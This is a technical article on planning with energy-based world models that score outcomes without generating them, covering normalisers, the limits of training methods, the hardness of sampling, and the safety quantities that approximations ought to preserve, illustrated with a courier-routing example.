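# Planning with world models that can score outcomes but cannot generate them

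## What it means to score outcomes without generating them

A world model is a program, usually learned from data, that predicts what will happen if an agent acts in a certain way. An agent plans with such a model by trying out actions in it before taking any in the world. Many planning methods assume that the model works like a simulator, which takes a situation and an action and produces a possible future.

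Some world models take a situation, an action and a proposed future, and return a score for how plausible that future is. They offer no quick way to generate futures in proportion to their probability. An agent with only this kind of model can score any future it thinks of, but it has to find those futures some other way. This limitation matters most for safety, because the chance of an accident depends on all the possible futures together and can't be worked out from the score of any single one.

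### Energy, weight and normaliser

A score, in the sense that matters for planning, is the number a model gives a proposed outcome. (Statisticians also use the word for the gradient of the log-density, which is a different object.) An energy is a score for which lower means more plausible. To get from energies to probabilities, one first turns each energy E into a weight, exp(−E), which is always positive and shrinks as the energy grows. Then one divides each weight by the sum of all of them. That sum is the normaliser, written Z, and the literature often calls it the partition function. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial that recasts much of the field in these terms, give the definition as

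$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} \exp(-E(x')),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when outcomes vary continuously. The distribution p is the target distribution, the one from which a planner would like samples.

If three outcomes have energies 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. These sum to Z = 1.503, so the probabilities are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. Adding a fourth outcome with energy 0 raises Z to 2.503, which lowers the first outcome's probability to 40 percent even though its energy has not changed. An outcome's probability therefore depends on the energies of all the possible outcomes.

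The number of possible outcomes grows very fast. For a delivery round in a town with 100 streets, each either clear or blocked, an outcome is a list of 100 yes-or-no facts. A computer can work out the weight of one list almost instantly, but Z sums the weights of all 2^100 possible lists, about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that added a billion billion terms a second would need roughly 40,000 years.

Z is hard to compute both because it has so many terms and because the streets interact. If each street contributed a separate term to the energy, Z would factor into a product of 100 two-term sums, which is easy to compute. But a blocked bridge fills the roads around it, and an energy with such interactions generally can't be factored this way. Continuous outcomes raise the same difficulty. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) contrasts the next word of a sentence,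 where a model can list a probability for each word in the dictionary, with the next frame of a video, where no such list is feasible.

### Evaluators and generators

Learning theorists distinguish evaluators from generators, though in everyday talk having either one counts as "having a model". An evaluator is a program that returns an outcome's probability, while a generator turns random bits into outcomes that each appear with the right probability. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, traces the distinction to work by Michael Kearns and colleagues on learning distributions, and explains that with unlimited computing either program yields the other. To generate an outcome using an evaluator, one can lay the probabilities of all outcomes end to end along a line of length one, pick a random point, and take the outcome whose segment contains it. To find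 an outcome's probability using a generator that takes r random bits, one can run it on all 2^r bit strings and calculate the fraction that produce that outcome. Both methods go through a list that doubles in length with every added bit, so neither is practical in high dimensions. Cryptographers have even built distributions that are easy to evaluate but that they believe are hard to sample.

Autoregressive models, which include nearly all large language models, can both score and generate outcomes. They split an outcome into a sequence and give the probability of each element given the earlier ones. For the 100 streets, such a model would give the probability that the first street is blocked, then the probability for the second given the first, and so on. Each step needs a normaliser of only two terms, so the model sums 200 terms in total instead of 1.27 × 10^30. Multiplying the hundred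 conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole list, and drawing the streets one at a time gives a sample. Normalising flows, which transform simple random noise with an invertible network, also do both.

This convenience requires the designer to fix an order and normalise at every step. Dawid and LeCun regard this normalisation as harmful for planning because of the label bias problem. When a model normalises the transitions out of each state separately, a state with only one transition passes all its probability to the next state, however badly that transition fits the evidence.

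Unlike score-only models, simulators can generate outcomes but cannot readily score them. A traffic simulator can generate a morning of traffic, but finding the probability of that exact morning would require adding up the probabilities of every combination of internal random choices that leads to it. Tewari points out that generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real data, have the same limitation.

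A score-only model assigns outcomes weights that are easy to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to sample from it exactly. Strictly, it isn't an evaluator either, because it returns a weight and not a probability. Knowing the normalizing constant Z would turn the weights into probabilities, but the model could still be unable to generate outcomes.

### Three kinds of score-only model

Energy-based models of transitions are the most literal case of scoring without generating. *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Du, Lin and Mordatch, 2019) trains a network that takes a robot's current state and a proposed next state and returns an energy, which is low when the robot could plausibly move from the first to the second. A path's energy is the sum of the energies of its steps. A goal adds another energy term, the squared distance between the path's last state and the goal state.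 Training lowers the energy of transitions the robot actually made and raises the energy of those the planner proposed.

Du and colleagues had to approximate to get paths out of this model. They started from a smooth path, made many copies with random disturbances, weighted each copy by exp(−energy), moved the path to the weighted average and repeated. A separate program then worked out which action leads from each state to the next. On a simulated seven-jointed arm that learned as it went, the planner's total reward was −3,782, against −9,360 for an ordinary network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reward is minus the arm's distance to its target, so closer to zero is better. Because it measures only distance, a planner can do well on it while producing paths in quite the wrong proportions.

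When the model takes the action as input, the energy becomes E(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Dai and Du write the normaliser of such a model as Z(s, a), so each state-action pair has its own normaliser.

A verifier is a model or program that grades a finished or partial answer but does not produce one. Software tests are one example. A verifier for delivery plans could read a finished schedule, check every parcel against its time window and every driver against the legal limit on hours, and return 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The check takes milliseconds, but finding a schedule that passes may take a long search.

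This kind of grade measures how good a plan is, not how plausible an outcome is. It defines a probability distribution only when combined with other components, which in Dai and Du's formulation are a generator that drafts answers and a temperature λ that sets how heavily the verifier counts. A draft's weight is its probability under the generator times exp(r/λ), where r is the grade. With a pass-or-fail verifier, as λ goes to zero, the target distribution becomes the generator's distribution restricted to drafts that pass. One can sample it exactly by drafting until something passes, which takes an average of 1/(pass rate) drafts, or 10,000 if one schedule in 10,000 is acceptable. A delivery firm could tolerate that number, but the method is hopeless when the pass rate is one in a trillion.

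The remaining kind is a Bayesian belief over theories. Bayes' rule gives a theory's posterior, which is its probability after seeing some data. The rule multiplies the theory's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the data if the theory is true), then divides by the sum of these products over all theories. Suppose a courier firm has had three late mornings in a week and considers two theories. The first, that a certain bridge ices over on cold nights, has a prior of 0.2 and gives the three delays a probability of 0.3. The second, that the bridge does not ice over, has a prior of 0.8 and gives them a probability of 0.05. The products are 0.06 and 0.04, which sum to 0.10, so the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4.

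With two theories, the total of prior times likelihood is easy to compute. If each theory instead specifies which of 100 streets ice over, prior times likelihood is still quick to compute for any one theory, but the total again has 1.27 × 10^30 terms. The negative logarithm of prior times likelihood is an energy, and the total over theories is its normaliser. Without this total, a firm can compute its degree of belief in each theory only up to a constant factor.

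### A courier with two routes

Suppose an automated courier has to choose between route A and route B. Each route has three possible outcomes: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or the van crashes. The courier's world model returns a weight for each outcome on each route.

| Outcome | Weight on A | Probability on A | Weight on B | Probability on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered on time | 90 | 90% | 120 | 60% |
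| Late | 9 | 9% | 60 | 30% |
| Crash | 1 | 1% | 20 | 10% |
| Total (Z for weights) | 100 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

The model supplies only the weight columns. The probability columns come from dividing each weight by Z, the total weight for that route, which is 100 for route A and 200 for route B. These totals are easy to compute with only three outcomes. In a realistic model, an outcome would be a full account of the journey, including every vehicle, signal and pedestrian. The planner could look up the weight of any journey it specified, but it would not have the total for either route.

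### What an agent needs from its model

Agents use a world model for four things, and they differ in how much they suffer from the missing normaliser.

Comparing plans is the least affected. If a single verifier grades all the candidate plans on one scale, the agent can pick the plan with the highest grade and needs neither samples nor Z. Comparing two outcomes of the same action is equally easy, since both weights are divided by the same Z. On route A, an on-time delivery is 90 times as probable as a crash, whatever the value of Z. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes across two actions is harder, because each action has its own Z.

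An average over outcomes, such as a route's expected delay, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An agent that has samples can estimate it by averaging their values, without knowing the normalizing constant Z. Knowing Z without having samples is less helpful, because the agent can convert any weight into a probability but must still sum over every outcome.

Exploration means acting partly to learn. One standard method requires drawing a theory at random from the posterior and acting for a while as if it were true. The courier firm above would assume the bridge was icy and avoid it on about six cold mornings in ten, and would use it on the rest, thereby testing both theories.

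To estimate the risk of harm, a planner must either add up the weights of all harmful outcomes and divide by Z, or draw many outcomes and count the harmful ones. A thousand exact draws for route B would contain about 100 crashes, give or take ten, so the planner could estimate the risk at near 10 percent without knowing that Z is 200. Rarer harms require many more draws.

Part of the current interest in planning from scores comes from a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, to treat reasoning and planning as energy minimisation. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, he describes a module that finds the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated future cost and outputs the first action. Researchers have since built small planners along these lines. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*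 (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) describes one that measures energy as distance from a goal in a learned representation.

The argument for leaving Z out is that making a decision only requires comparing options. A driver needs the right manoeuvre to have the lowest energy, and Dawid and LeCun consider the probabilities of the other manoeuvres irrelevant as long as they are smaller. This is right for an agent that only has to pick the best answer to a fixed question. Dawid and LeCun also acknowledge that leaving Z out makes uncertainty hard to read and leaves energies in arbitrary units, so the energies of two separately trained models can't be combined in any straightforward way. In the three-outcome example, doubling the energies to 0, 2 and 4 keeps their order but raises the probability of the first outcome from 67 to 87 percent. That change makes no difference to an agent that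 only picks the lowest energy, but it matters for one that must keep the risk of a crash under some limit.

### Five quantities to protect

Since nobody can compute the target distribution exactly, a working planner approximates it, for example with a limited number of draws, a trained sampler or an estimate of Z. An approximation can be accurate on average and still invalidate a safety argument made for the exact model. The argument carries over only if the approximation preserves five properties, called the protected quantities.

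- The order of actions. Route A beats route B for anybody who prefers punctuality to delay and delay to a crash, and an approximation that reversed the two would send the van down the more dangerous road with every other part of the system working as designed.
- The probability of harm. Operators set limits on risk as numbers, so a firm that tolerates a 2 percent chance of a crash is badly served by an estimate of 1 percent for a route where the truth is 10.
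- The presence of rare outcomes. Fifty exact draws for route A contain no crash at all about 60 percent of the time, and a planner that never meets an accident in its model has no reason to prepare for one.
- Closeness to reference behaviour. Evidence that a system is safe usually comes from watching some known way of acting, perhaps that of human couriers, and it loses force as the planner drifts away from that. Drift also gives errors more room: in Dai and Du's account of verifiers, the distance between the target distribution and the original generator limits how far a planner can exploit an inaccurate grade.
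- The frequency of vetoes. Suppose a safety check blocks any route with a crash risk above 5 percent. On the exact numbers it always blocks B and never blocks A. If the approximation puts the risks too low, the check stops firing; if it puts them too high, the check blocks everything, and the people in charge learn to override it.

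## Finding out what the scores determine and whether the model can be sampled

Most training methods leave some features of the energy function undetermined, so two energy functions can fit the same data equally well and still imply different probabilities of a crash. Even a fully correct energy function may be impossible to sample from in a reasonable time. Anyone who plans with a score-only model therefore needs to know which training method produced its energy function and whether any efficient program can sample from the distribution it defines.

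### Free constants

Fitting an energy to data means adjusting it until the observed outcomes have the right share of the total weight. That share depends on the normaliser Z, which is intractable, so most training methods avoid computing it.

Ranking noise-contrastive estimation makes the model pick a real outcome out of a line-up. The trainer hides one observed outcome among K decoys from a noise distribution p_n, which can be any distribution that is easy both to sample and to evaluate. Dai and Du derive the model's probability that candidate i is the real one:

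$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(-E(x_i))/p_n(x_i)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} \exp(-E(x_k))/p_n(x_k)}.$$

Training raises this probability for the right answer. Z would divide every term, so it cancels.

Suppose the van took route B and arrived late, and the decoys were an on-time delivery and a crash, drawn from a noise distribution that proposes all three outcomes equally often. If the model gives the on-time delivery a weight of 120, the late one 60 and the crash 20, it picks the real outcome with probability 60/200, or 30 percent. Dividing all three weights by 40 gives 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability is still 30 percent, so both sets of weights fit the training data equally well. But a crash on A has a weight of 1, so a crash on B weighs 20 times as much under the first set and half as much under the second. Training leaves a scaling constant like this undetermined for every combination of state and action,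 so a planner that compares raw energies across actions may be ranking them by arbitrary constants.

Binary noise-contrastive estimation trains the model to classify outcomes, one at a time, as real or noise. With one noise outcome per real one, the correct probability of "real" is p/(p + p_n), where p is the outcome's true probability and p_n is its probability under the noise distribution. This depends on the actual size of p. A late arrival on route B has p = 0.3 and p_n = 0.333, so the correct probability of "real" is 47 percent. A model that used the raw weight of 60 as p would give 99 percent. Training corrects this error by adjusting a constant c that is subtracted from the log-weight. If the model family contains the true distribution, c converges to log Z as data accumulate, which is 5.30 for route B and 4.61 for route A.

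Each input needs its own constant, as Dai and Du point out, so a planner needs a second network that predicts c from the state and action. One way to train such a network uses the identity

$$\log Z = \min_{\tau}\,\{\tau + Z e^{-\tau} - 1\},$$

where the minimum lies at τ = log Z. Because Z enters linearly, samples from a simple base distribution give an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, although the exponentials can overflow when energies vary widely. The resulting constant is only as good as any other network output. For a state and action unlike those in training, it is an extrapolation.

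Both methods also depend on the noise distribution. It has to give positive probability to everything the data can contain, and it should resemble the data, because a classifier that separates the two easily learns little about either. An outcome that appears in neither the data nor the noise never enters the loss, so its energy is whatever the network extrapolates. Rare accidents are the outcomes most likely to be missing from both.

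Some implementations leave out the division by p_n. Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, examined implicit behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns an energy over observations and actions from human demonstrations, then chooses the action that minimises it. They found that its loss ignores how the decoys were distributed, and argued that such a loss fits a ratio of two densities. Suppose the decoys for route B are on-time deliveries 60 percent of the time, delays 39 percent and crashes 1 percent. Without the division, the weights converge to values proportional to 1, 0.77 and 10, so the crash looks by far the most plausible outcome, although its true probability is 10 percent.

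### The share of each mode

Score matching takes its name from the statisticians' sense of "score", the gradient of the log-density. That gradient equals −∇E, because log Z does not vary with the outcome. Training minimises the Fisher divergence, which is the average squared difference between the model's gradient and that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but Aapo Hyvärinen showed that an integration by parts removes it, leaving a loss that Dai and Du write as

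$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x E_\theta(x)\|^2 - \operatorname{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 E_\theta(x)\right)\right].$$

This needs no samples from the model and no noise distribution. A gradient removes constants, so the constant for each state and action is undetermined here too.

A worse problem arises when the outcomes form several modes, meaning regions of high probability with improbable outcomes between them. Let p₀ be the distribution of ordinary journeys, p₁ that of crashes and γ the share of crashes, so that p = (1 − γ)p₀ + γp₁. Among ordinary journeys p₁ is practically zero, so log p is close to log(1 − γ) + log p₀. Its gradient is then nearly the gradient of log p₀, which doesn't depend on γ. The same happens among crashes, where p₀ is practically zero. The gradient depends noticeably on γ only between the modes, where there are almost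 no data.

As an example of the effect, suppose the data are split equally between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, but a model splits them 90 to 10. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the Fisher divergence is about 0.34. If they are ten apart, it is about 0.000015, and someone training the model would mistake it for an excellent fit. At that distance, the model's average log-likelihood is still 0.51 lower than the correct model's.

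*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) calls score matching "completely blind" to the relative mass of disconnected components. As a workaround, it suggests clustering the data, fitting a model to each cluster, and weighting each model by the number of observations in its cluster. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) reports that Wenliang and Kanagawa demonstrated this insensitivity in one-dimensional mixtures in 2020.

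Discrete outcomes have the same problem. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) updates beliefs about a model's parameters using a discrete version of the Fisher divergence. When the model had two well-separated components, that divergence was nearly constant across mixing proportions, so the data could hardly change beliefs about the proportion. Pseudolikelihood, which trains a model to predict each variable from all the others, has the same weakness. Suppose a marathon closes 40 of the 100 streets on a few mornings a year. The state of any 99 streets makes it obvious whether the marathon is on, so predicting the hundredth gives almost no information about how often marathons happen.

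Adding noise to the data helps, because it spreads the modes until they overlap while leaving their shares unchanged. Diffusion models, which generate outcomes by removing noise step by step, learn the gradient at many noise levels. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, measure how much this helps with an index:

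$$L(\gamma^*) = \inf_{\gamma} \frac{\ell(\gamma, \gamma^*)}{(\gamma - \gamma^*)^2},$$

where γ* is the true share and ℓ is the training loss, averaged over noise levels, of a model with share γ. The squared error in the share is at most the loss divided by the index. With a loss of 0.001 and an index of 0.1, the learned share of crashes is within 0.1 of the truth. For route B, where the truth is 0.1, that still permits a model with no crashes at all. With an index of 0.001 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

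For mixtures with two modes, Dennehy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradients at an intermediate noise level allow a smaller worst-case error than noise-free gradients. They also prove a lower bound on the index for Gaussian mixtures in any number of dimensions. Their experiments show that a poor choice of noise levels can lower the index and make a model give one mode too much weight. But this remedy produces a generator, and an energy trained by score matching at one low noise level still has the defect.

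### Energies that work only with their own sampler

Maximum likelihood does determine the share of each mode, though it still leaves the constant for each state and action free. The gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)],$$

so training lowers the energy of observed outcomes and raises the energy of outcomes drawn from the model. The second term requires samples, which a score-only model can't supply. In practice trainers use the end points of short random walks that drift towards low energy. A walk needs time to mix, that is, to approach its target distribution whatever its starting point, and these walks usually stop long before that.

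The equation shows that training settles when the averages over the data and over the walks' end points agree. This makes the walks' output resemble the data without requiring exp(−E) to do so. Suppose each walk starts from an observed journey on route B and is too short to cross from one mode to another. A tenth of the walks start among the crashes, so a tenth end there. Raising the energy of the whole crash mode by a constant changes both averages equally, so the gradient is zero and training never corrects the crash weight, whether it is 20 or 2. When walks start from random noise, the mode each one ends in depends largely on which valley lies downhill of its starting point. Training then shapes the valleys to suit the walk's length and step size.

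Ta and colleagues found how far practice can depart from theory. A Langevin walk moves a candidate y by

$$y \leftarrow y - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\nabla_y E + \sqrt{\lambda}\,\omega,$$

where ω is standard Gaussian noise. The published code for implicit behaviour cloning in effect multiplied the noise by λ instead of its square root, and by a further factor that Ta and colleagues typically set to 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the noise is then a thousand times too small. The faulty walk nevertheless trained better policies than the correct one in their experiments, and many short walks did better than one long walk. They suggest that it works by digging deep, narrow valleys around the demonstrated actions. That suits a robot that only looks for the lowest point, but the depth of such a valley is no guide to an action's probability.

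Documentation for a trained energy function rarely covers what its scores determine or whether the model can be sampled. The checks below need only the model and its data, and sometimes a second training run.

| Training method | What it leaves undetermined | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking noise-contrastive estimation | A constant for each state and action | Compare two actions known to have the same effects; their energies should agree |
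| Binary noise-contrastive estimation | Nothing in principle, if c depends on state and action | Add up the normalised weights in a case small enough to list; they should sum to 1 |
| Score matching at one noise level, or pseudolikelihood | The same constant, and nearly all information about the share of each mode | Delete half the records of one mode and retrain; if the energies barely change, training never used the share |
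| Maximum likelihood with short walks | The same constant, and whatever the walks are too short to reveal | Run the walk ten times longer than in training; the outcomes should still look real |

When an energy is trained as a distance or with a margin, Dai and Du advise treating it as an objective to minimise, because nothing in its training makes exp(−E) a probability. By contrast, a Bayesian posterior with computable likelihoods is known except for one overall constant.

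### What counts as a generator

If the energy passes every check, the next question is whether an efficient program can sample from it. The answer depends on how much error one allows. The usual standard, like the distinction between evaluators and generators, goes back to Kearns and colleagues in 1994. As stated in *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* (Nietner, 2023), it requires a learner to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, an efficient generator or evaluator for some distribution within total variation distance ε of the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

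This standard is too loose to ensure safety when harms are rare. Crashes on route A have a total probability of 1 percent, so a generator that never produced one would be only 0.01 from the truth. A theorem that guarantees samples "within 0.05" therefore doesn't rule out a generator that omits rare harms entirely.

Kearns and colleagues also built a distribution that no efficient learner can reproduce from samples alone. Its outcomes are pairs (x, f(x)), where f is a pseudorandom function, which no efficient test can tell from a truly random function. Anyone who knows f can generate such pairs immediately, so the task is hard only for a learner who doesn't know the formula. A planner with a score-only model already has the formula, so the relevant question is whether sampling can be hard even for someone who knows every weight.

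### Counting and sampling

Computing Z is a form of counting. If every acceptable outcome has weight 1 and every other has weight 0, Z is the number of acceptable outcomes. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that, for a wide class of problems, approximate counting and approximate sampling are about equally hard, because each can be reduced to the other. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) uses both reductions, in versions that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989.

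Dividing an outcome's known weight by its probability, estimated from samples, gives an estimate of Z. On route B, exact draws would show on-time deliveries about 60 percent of the time. An on-time delivery weighs 120, so Z is about 120/0.6 = 200. With 100 streets, any particular outcome is too rare to appear in a sample, so its probability has to be estimated one street at a time. The first step estimates the fraction of draws in which the first street is clear, the next estimates the fraction in which the second is clear among draws with the first fixed as clear, and so on. The product of the 100 fractions is the probability of the outcome. The number of samples grows as n²/ε² for n variables and a relative error of ε, which is on the order of a million for 100 streets and 10 percent error. The method needs samples drawn with some streets held fixed, so ordinary draws are not enough.

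To go from counting to sampling, one computes the total weight of the outcomes in which the first street is blocked and the total weight of those in which it is clear. One then chooses blocked or clear at random, with probabilities proportional to these totals, fixes the result and moves to the next street. If each total is off by 10 percent, the errors can compound to a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 streets. Sinclair and Jerrum devised a random walk that tolerates such errors by sometimes going back to redo earlier choices.

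A method that could estimate every normaliser reliably and with little compute, including those with some variables fixed, would also provide a sampler. If a model is hard to sample from, estimating all these normalisers is therefore hard too, and planners cannot use them to get around the difficulty of sampling.

### The threshold in Ising models

An Ising model gives each of n variables a value of +1 or −1, and gives a configuration x the weight

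$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}x_i x_j + \sum_i h_i x_i\right).$$

Physicists introduced the Ising model to describe magnets, but it can also describe blocked streets. Each street has the value +1 if it is blocked and −1 if it is clear. J_ij sets how strongly streets i and j tend to share a state, and h_i sets how prone street i is to blockage. For 100 streets, scoring a configuration takes a few thousand multiplications.

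The difficulty of sampling depends on the spectral width of J, its largest eigenvalue minus its smallest. Earlier work showed that when the width is below 1, efficient algorithms can sample from a model given its parameters, and can learn a generator from a moderate number of samples. Risteski and Vuong show that this guarantee ends at 1 by constructing, for every constant γ above 1, a family of Ising models with spectral width between 1 and γ for which no efficient algorithm can learn to sample, even given the exact parameters and polynomially many samples. The interactions at each variable in these models are bounded, so known algorithms can efficiently learn J and h from data, and therefore the scores, even though no efficient algorithm can learn a generator.

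A simple case illustrates why 1 matters. Suppose every pair of the 100 streets has the same interaction, β/100, and no street is more prone to blockage than any other. The spectral width is then β. When β is below 1, about half the streets are blocked on a typical morning. Above 1, the distribution splits into two modes, and at β = 1.2 a typical morning has either about 83 or about 17 blocked streets. This model is still easy to sample because a configuration's weight depends only on the number of blocked streets, which can take only 101 values. The models that are hard to sample use such two-mode clusters as components.

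The hardness comes from digital signatures. A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature fits a message. Without the private key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many other messages of its choice. Risteski and Vuong turn the checking procedure into an energy as follows.

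1. They write the check as a circuit of logic gates, assign a variable to every input and every gate, and add energy terms that penalise any gate whose output does not match its inputs.
2. They add strong terms that fix the variables for the public key, and fix the final output at "accept". Nearly all the weight then falls evenly on configurations that spell out a message, a valid signature for it and the steps of the check.
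3. The interactions in this model are very strong. To weaken them, they replace each variable with a large two-mode cluster, whose majority plays the role of the original value, and link the clusters through many weak connections. The spectral width falls to just above 1, and the probability of each pattern of majorities stays within a small constant factor of its original value.

The proof turns a successful learner into a forger. The forger obtains signatures for some random messages, encodes them as training samples, computes the model's parameters from the public key, and gives both to the learner. If the learner outputs a configuration that encodes a valid signature for a new message, the forger has broken the scheme. Since the scheme is secure, this almost never happens. The output almost always either repeats a message from the training samples or encodes an invalid signature, and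 the model gives invalid configurations almost no probability.

Formally, let N be the number of variables, X the training samples and Ψ the map that reads off the message. For each model there is a set Λ of configurations whose total probability is at most exp(−N^{Ω(1)}), where N^{Ω(1)} means at least some fixed positive power of N. Every efficient learner's output y satisfies

$$\Pr\left[y \in \Psi^{-1}(\Psi(X)) \cup \Lambda\right] \ge 1 - \exp(-N^{\Omega(1)}).$$

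The first set represents memorising, which here means reusing a message from the training samples, even if the rest of the configuration differs. The second represents what Risteski and Vuong call hallucination. The theorem covers every efficient learner, including trained neural samplers. It also rules out even the more modest task of turning k samples into a slightly larger set that passes for fresh draws.

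Either failure would lead to worse plans. A planner that memorised would rehearse only the mornings in its log, so it would never prepare for an accident that hadn't already happened. If it hallucinated, it would prepare for impossible accidents or rely on good luck that could never occur. Memorising is harder to notice because each output looks plausible by itself. In these models, an efficient test can expose both failures, but it needs the training samples for comparison.

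### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes that the computational Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in certain groups used in cryptography. The problem is to compute g^{ab} from g, g^a and g^b without knowing a or b. For example, given g = 2, g^a = 8 and g^b = 9 modulo 23, the answer is 16. With numbers this small, trial and error quickly shows that 8 is 2³ and 9 is 2⁵, so the answer is 2¹⁵, which is 16 modulo 23. In groups of cryptographic size, no known method is fast enough on ordinary computers. Risteski and Vuong also prove a general version for any signature scheme with certain regularity properties, so if someone found a fast solution to the Diffie–Hellman problem, the main theorem would no longer hold up, but the approach might still work with another scheme.

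For a planner, this is a worst-case result. A random public key gives a hard model with overwhelming probability, but only within a purpose-built family, and the theorem gives no reason to think a traffic model belongs to it. The construction near the threshold is also enormous. The theorem's bound on the number of variables grows roughly as the twelfth power of the circuit's size, so a circuit with a thousand variables could become a model with about 10^36. Models with strong interactions are a more realistic concern, because the construction needs no clusters there and the hard model is no bigger than the circuit.

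There is also a general reason to expect that an efficient generator exists. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, observe that if ordinary computers can efficiently simulate any physical process, then every distribution that occurs in practice has an efficient generator. If so, an accurate model of a town's traffic has one, because traffic is a physical process, although finding the generator from the scores may still be hard. The argument also covers only outcomes as they naturally occur, which are often not what planners need.

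### Conditioning on evidence

A planner may want to sample only the mornings consistent with this morning's radio report, or only the journeys that end in a crash, to see how crashes happen. Such conditioning can make an easily sampled distribution hard to sample, as in the signature construction. Before step 2 fixes any variables, anyone can sample the distribution exactly by choosing random bits for the key, the message and the signature, running the check, and recording every gate's output. Conditioning on a particular public key and on the output "accept" leaves only valid signed messages, so sampling then requires forging signatures.

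Conditioning is hard because of the distribution, whatever kind of generator produces it. A diffusion model that reproduced the unconditioned distribution exactly would be just as hard to condition as the circuit.

The simplest way to condition a generator is to draw outcomes until one fits the evidence, as with a pass-or-fail verifier. That takes ten draws on average for a crash on route B, but 1.27 × 10^30 if the evidence fixes 100 independent facts, each with a 50% chance of being true. A common alternative for diffusion models is to add a gradient for the evidence at each noise level. Dai and Du warn that the sum of two such gradients is not the gradient of the combined distribution once noise is added, so the samples need correcting with random walks on the combined energy.

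Conditioning an energy-based model, by contrast, only requires holding some variables fixed, which changes the normaliser but not the energy. A score-only model therefore keeps the same form after conditioning, while a generator may lose its ability to sample directly. A planner that has a good simulator but uses it mostly for conditional queries can end up with the same sampling problem as a planner that has only scores.

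Sampling only the answers that pass a verifier can be harder still. Blanc and colleagues study what they call evasive sets, whose members are easy to check but which any efficient generator almost always misses, apart from a limited number of members stored in the generator. In the Ising models, an efficient generator might exist for each key and merely be hard to find (the signer, who has the private key, has one), whereas an evasive set has no efficient generator. The existence of large evasive sets with easy checks is a conjecture, and a proof would show that P does not equal NP. Blanc and colleagues prove the conjecture in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same random function.

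### Deciding which case applies

The cases below run from easiest to hardest, and a planner can use the first that fits.

- The outcomes are few enough to list. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion outcomes, and a computer can add up their weights in minutes at most. Z, exact samples and the probability of harm all follow, and any free constants disappear in the division.
- The energy factorises. If the streets form a line and each interacts only with its neighbours, one can sum over them in order, which takes about 400 terms for 100 streets instead of 2^100. The sums also supply the probability of each street given the earlier ones, so one can then draw the streets one at a time, as Tewari describes for autoregressive models. The method remains practical while each variable interacts with only a few others in a nearly tree-like pattern.
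- There is a single mode. For an Ising model, a spectral width below 1 guarantees efficient sampling, and computing the width takes a fraction of a second for 100 streets. For smooth outcomes, a convex energy is a comparable sign. A neural network rarely comes with such a guarantee, and walks that all arrive at the same place are only weak evidence, since they may all have missed the same mode.
- There are several modes. Sampling within each may be easy, but an ordinary walk can take impossibly long to cross between them, so the hard part is each mode's share of the total weight. One should first check that training determined those shares. If it did not, even a perfect sampler would return the wrong risk of a crash, and counting past outcomes in each mode will give a better estimate than the energy.
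- The model is adversarially hard. Warning signs are energies or verifiers that contain passwords, signatures or other checks designed to resist forgery, and long chains of exact logical constraints. No general method will produce faithful samples here, and a learned sampler that seems to succeed should be tested for memorising. The planner can still score any candidate it obtains in some other way. A claim about the probability of harm needs either a simpler model or evidence from outside the model.

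## Choosing plans from scores alone

A planner that cannot sample outcomes from its model can still propose plans, score each one with the model and look for the one with the lowest energy. This works well on many robot tasks. But the lowest-energy plan is not always the one the operators want, even when the model is exactly right, because the energy may not measure how well a plan will turn out on average.

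### How the search works

A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions between them. Dai and Du write the energy of a trajectory τ as a sum,

$$E(\tau) = -\sum_t \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \sum_t \log \pi_0(a_t\mid s_t) - \frac{R(\tau)}{\lambda},$$

where P is the transition probability, π₀ is a prior over actions (perhaps learned from human drivers), R is the total reward, and the temperature λ sets how heavily reward counts. A new obstacle or destination adds a term, and nothing else needs retraining.

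The cross-entropy method minimises an energy like this in five steps.

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences from a bell curve centred on the current plan.
2. Score each sequence, usually by running it through a model that predicts the next state.
3. Keep the best tenth or so.
4. Refit the centre and width of the bell curve to the sequences that remain.
5. Repeat for several rounds, carry out the first action or two, observe the result and start again.

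Path-integral control keeps all the sequences and moves the plan to their average, weighting each sequence by exp(−energy). If the model is differentiable, gradient descent can instead adjust a single plan in the direction that lowers its energy fastest.

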